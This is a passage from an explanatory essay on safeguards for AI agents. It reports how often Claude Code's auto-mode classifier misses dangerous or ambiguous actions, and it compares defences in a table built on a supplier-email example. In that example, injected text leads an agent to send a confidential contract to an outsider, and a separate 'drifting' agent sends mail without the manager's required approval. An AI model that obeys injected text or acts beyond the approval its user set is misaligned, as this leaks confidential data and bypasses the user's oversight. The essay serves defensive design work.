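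It is hard to tell how much auto mode itself reduces injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with it on, but the average success rate was only 0.09% with no permission checks. The evaluators had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to auto mode. Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of the injection results.

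A classifier may be worse at judging actions whose authorization is unclear than at catching plainly dangerous ones. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* (Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing), an article on a reposting site, reports a test in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked in 128 ambiguous scenarios. This is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because a destructive command is easier to recognize than a limit the user never stated.

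Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan arrives once and describes something the user cares about, whereas a command is one of dozens and may mean little without context. This suggests saving human approval for a few decisions that the user can understand. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts people click through may create only "the illusion of oversight".

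### Stopping the two sends

In the supplier-email example, prompt injection leads the agent to send the confidential contract to an outsider. With delegation drift, the agent sends a good reply to an honest supplier but without the manager's approval, because her rule requiring it was lost in a handoff.

| Defence | Does it stop the injected send? | Does it stop the drifting send? |
|---|---|---|
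| Training the model to rank instructions | Usually, but some wording may get through | No, because the worker never received the limit |
| Filtering incoming mail | Only if the filter recognizes the passage | No, because the email is honest |
| Allowing mail only to known suppliers | Yes, unless the attacker controls such an address | No, because the recipient is a known supplier |
| CaMeL, with a policy on who may receive contracts | Yes, if the origin tags survive every handoff | Only if another policy requires approval |
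| Grants that narrow, with sending allowed from the start | Yes, if they exclude the contract or the address | No |
| Grants that withhold sending until the manager approves a message | Yes, if she notices the contract | Yes |
| Mail software that holds every message for approval | Yes, if she notices the contract | Yes |
| No send tool | Yes | Yes |

A list of approved recipients is a good defence against theft, but it doesn't stop the reply caused by delegation drift, because that reply goes to the right person. The defences that stop both enforce the manager's original limit outside the agents, so they apply whether the agent was deceived or poorly instructed. The better of the two repairs that Xu and colleagues tested works in much the same way.

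How much work they create for the manager depends on how often she has to act. Approving six replies a week is little trouble, particularly as she asked to read them anyway. If she also had to approve every file search, she would probably soon approve everything by habit, including the contract. The software should let the agent read and draft within its limits without approval, and interrupt her only when a message is ready to send.

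None of this would reliably catch a false bank account number in a draft email. If payment details had their own field, software could require them to come from the company's supplier records, as ToolFence does for a payment. The free text of an email gives the software no separate value to check. A safer mail template would insert the account number from those records and give the model no place to write one.
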